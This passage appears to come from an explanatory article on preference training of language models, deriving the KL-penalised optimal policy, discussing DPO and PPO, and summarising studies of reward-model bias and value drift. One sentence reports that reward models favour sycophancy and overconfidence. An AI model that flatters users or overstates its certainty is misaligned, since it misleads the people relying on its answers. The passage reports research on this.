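The comparisons may also contain little evidence about whether love or freedom is the greatest thing. If so, two reward models could agree on nearly all comparisons like those in the data and still disagree about love and freedom. A few well-chosen questions would then help more than additional comparisons of the same kind.

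Closing the gap wouldn't show that the scores are right, because reward models with different origins can share a mistake. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found persistent biases in five high-quality reward models, involving answer length, sycophancy and overconfidence. They reduced some of the simpler biases by adjusting the models' internal representations after training, using little labelled data.

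### The same reward, different policies

Even identical reward models can produce different policies, because the starting language model matters again when developers train it to earn high scores. They usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model π₀, which is normally the language model as it was before this stage. The aim is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − λD(π, π₀),

where D is the relative entropy between the new policy and the reference model, with natural logarithms, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy is

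π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this formula for r and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes λ log Z(x) − λD(π, π*) for each prompt. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is highest when π equals π*, where the relative entropy is zero. Adding a constant C(x) to the reward multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor, so the policy stays the same.

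Suppose a child asks two language models whether to choose banking or medicine. Before training, the first says "banking" with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.2, matching the priors of learners A and B. Both then train on the same reward, which is 1 point higher for "medicine":

| Penalty strength λ | First model says "banking" | Second model says "banking" |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.90 | 0.20 |
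| 1 | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.0004 | 0.00001 |

The first model's odds on "banking" remain 36 times the second's in every row, as with A and B. The starting point would affect the result a second time if the first model's reward model also inherited a bias. If that reward model put "medicine" only 0.5 points ahead, the first model would say "banking" with probability 0.77 at λ = 0.5, instead of 0.55.

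Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/λ) as the evidence. The algebra is exact, but this prior is over answers, not reward functions, so the 0.9 is how often the model says "banking", not how likely banking is to be right. The designer also sets the strength of the evidence by choosing λ, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian view offers little guidance on such choices.

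If trained to the optimum without a penalty, both models would always say "medicine", and the difference between them would disappear. But each would also give only its highest-scoring answer to every prompt. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty keeps the policy close to the kinds of answers on which the reward model is accurate.

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) uses the formula to train without a separate reward model. It writes the reward as λ log(π/π₀) + λ log Z(x) and puts this into the Bradley-Terry loss. Z(x) cancels because it is constant for each prompt. The reference model π₀ stays in the loss, so DPO doesn't remove its influence.

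### Whether further training removes the difference

In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) followed language models through this stage. They trained instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on each of two preference datasets, using either DPO or *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a separate reward model. This gave eight combinations. At regular points during training, they asked the models what a speaker would say about, for example, a friend's disappointing cake. From the answers, they estimated how much weight each model gave to being informative, being kind and appearing to have the right balance of the two.

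The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. Qwen gave more weight to being informative than Llama did under both methods and both datasets. The dataset shifted each model's profile, but the two profiles did not converge. All the PPO runs used the same reward model, so differences in the reward can't explain why Qwen and Llama still differed in those runs.

Under PPO, one measure did converge across all four combinations. The balance between informativeness and kindness that the speaker wants to project settled near 0.7, where 1 means fully informative. Under DPO, it approached 1 for Qwen but stayed lower for Llama. Each preference stage made only one pass through the data, so the experiment can't show whether longer training would have brought the other measures together. The models had also already been instruction-tuned, so pretraining may not be the only source of their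 differences.

Other experiments show that training can overwrite a model's values if the data address them directly. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found that *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to imitate example answers, largely sets the model's positions on topics such as immigration. Later preference training on standard data changed those positions little, because the chosen and rejected answers usually expressed similar values. When they built pairs with clearly different values, preference training could change the model's positions. The similarity between answers in ordinary data may also help explain why tens of thousands of comparisons did not close the gap that Christian and colleagues found.

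The training method also matters. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, used survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently. They trained eleven versions of Llama 3.1 8B whose answers ranged from almost entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic, then trained each one further on different mixtures of the two sides' answers. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly even mixture brought every version to an even balance. DPO on a balanced mixture left each version close to where it started, and the most extreme versions needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach an even balance.

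The formula for the penalised optimum suggests why. If half the comparisons favour each side, the best-fitting rewards are equal, so the best policy is the reference model. At λ = 0.1, about 61 per cent of the comparisons would have to favour the less likely answer to move a model from odds of 99:1 to even odds. Supervised fine-tuning has no penalty for moving away from a reference model, so with enough training the model reproduces the mixture in its data.

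Two models that behave alike before preference training may still respond to it differently. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares models that saw different data at the end of pretraining but, after supervised fine-tuning, were closely matched in refusal rate, capability and instruction following. Preference training still affected them differently, depending on what they had seen last in pretraining.
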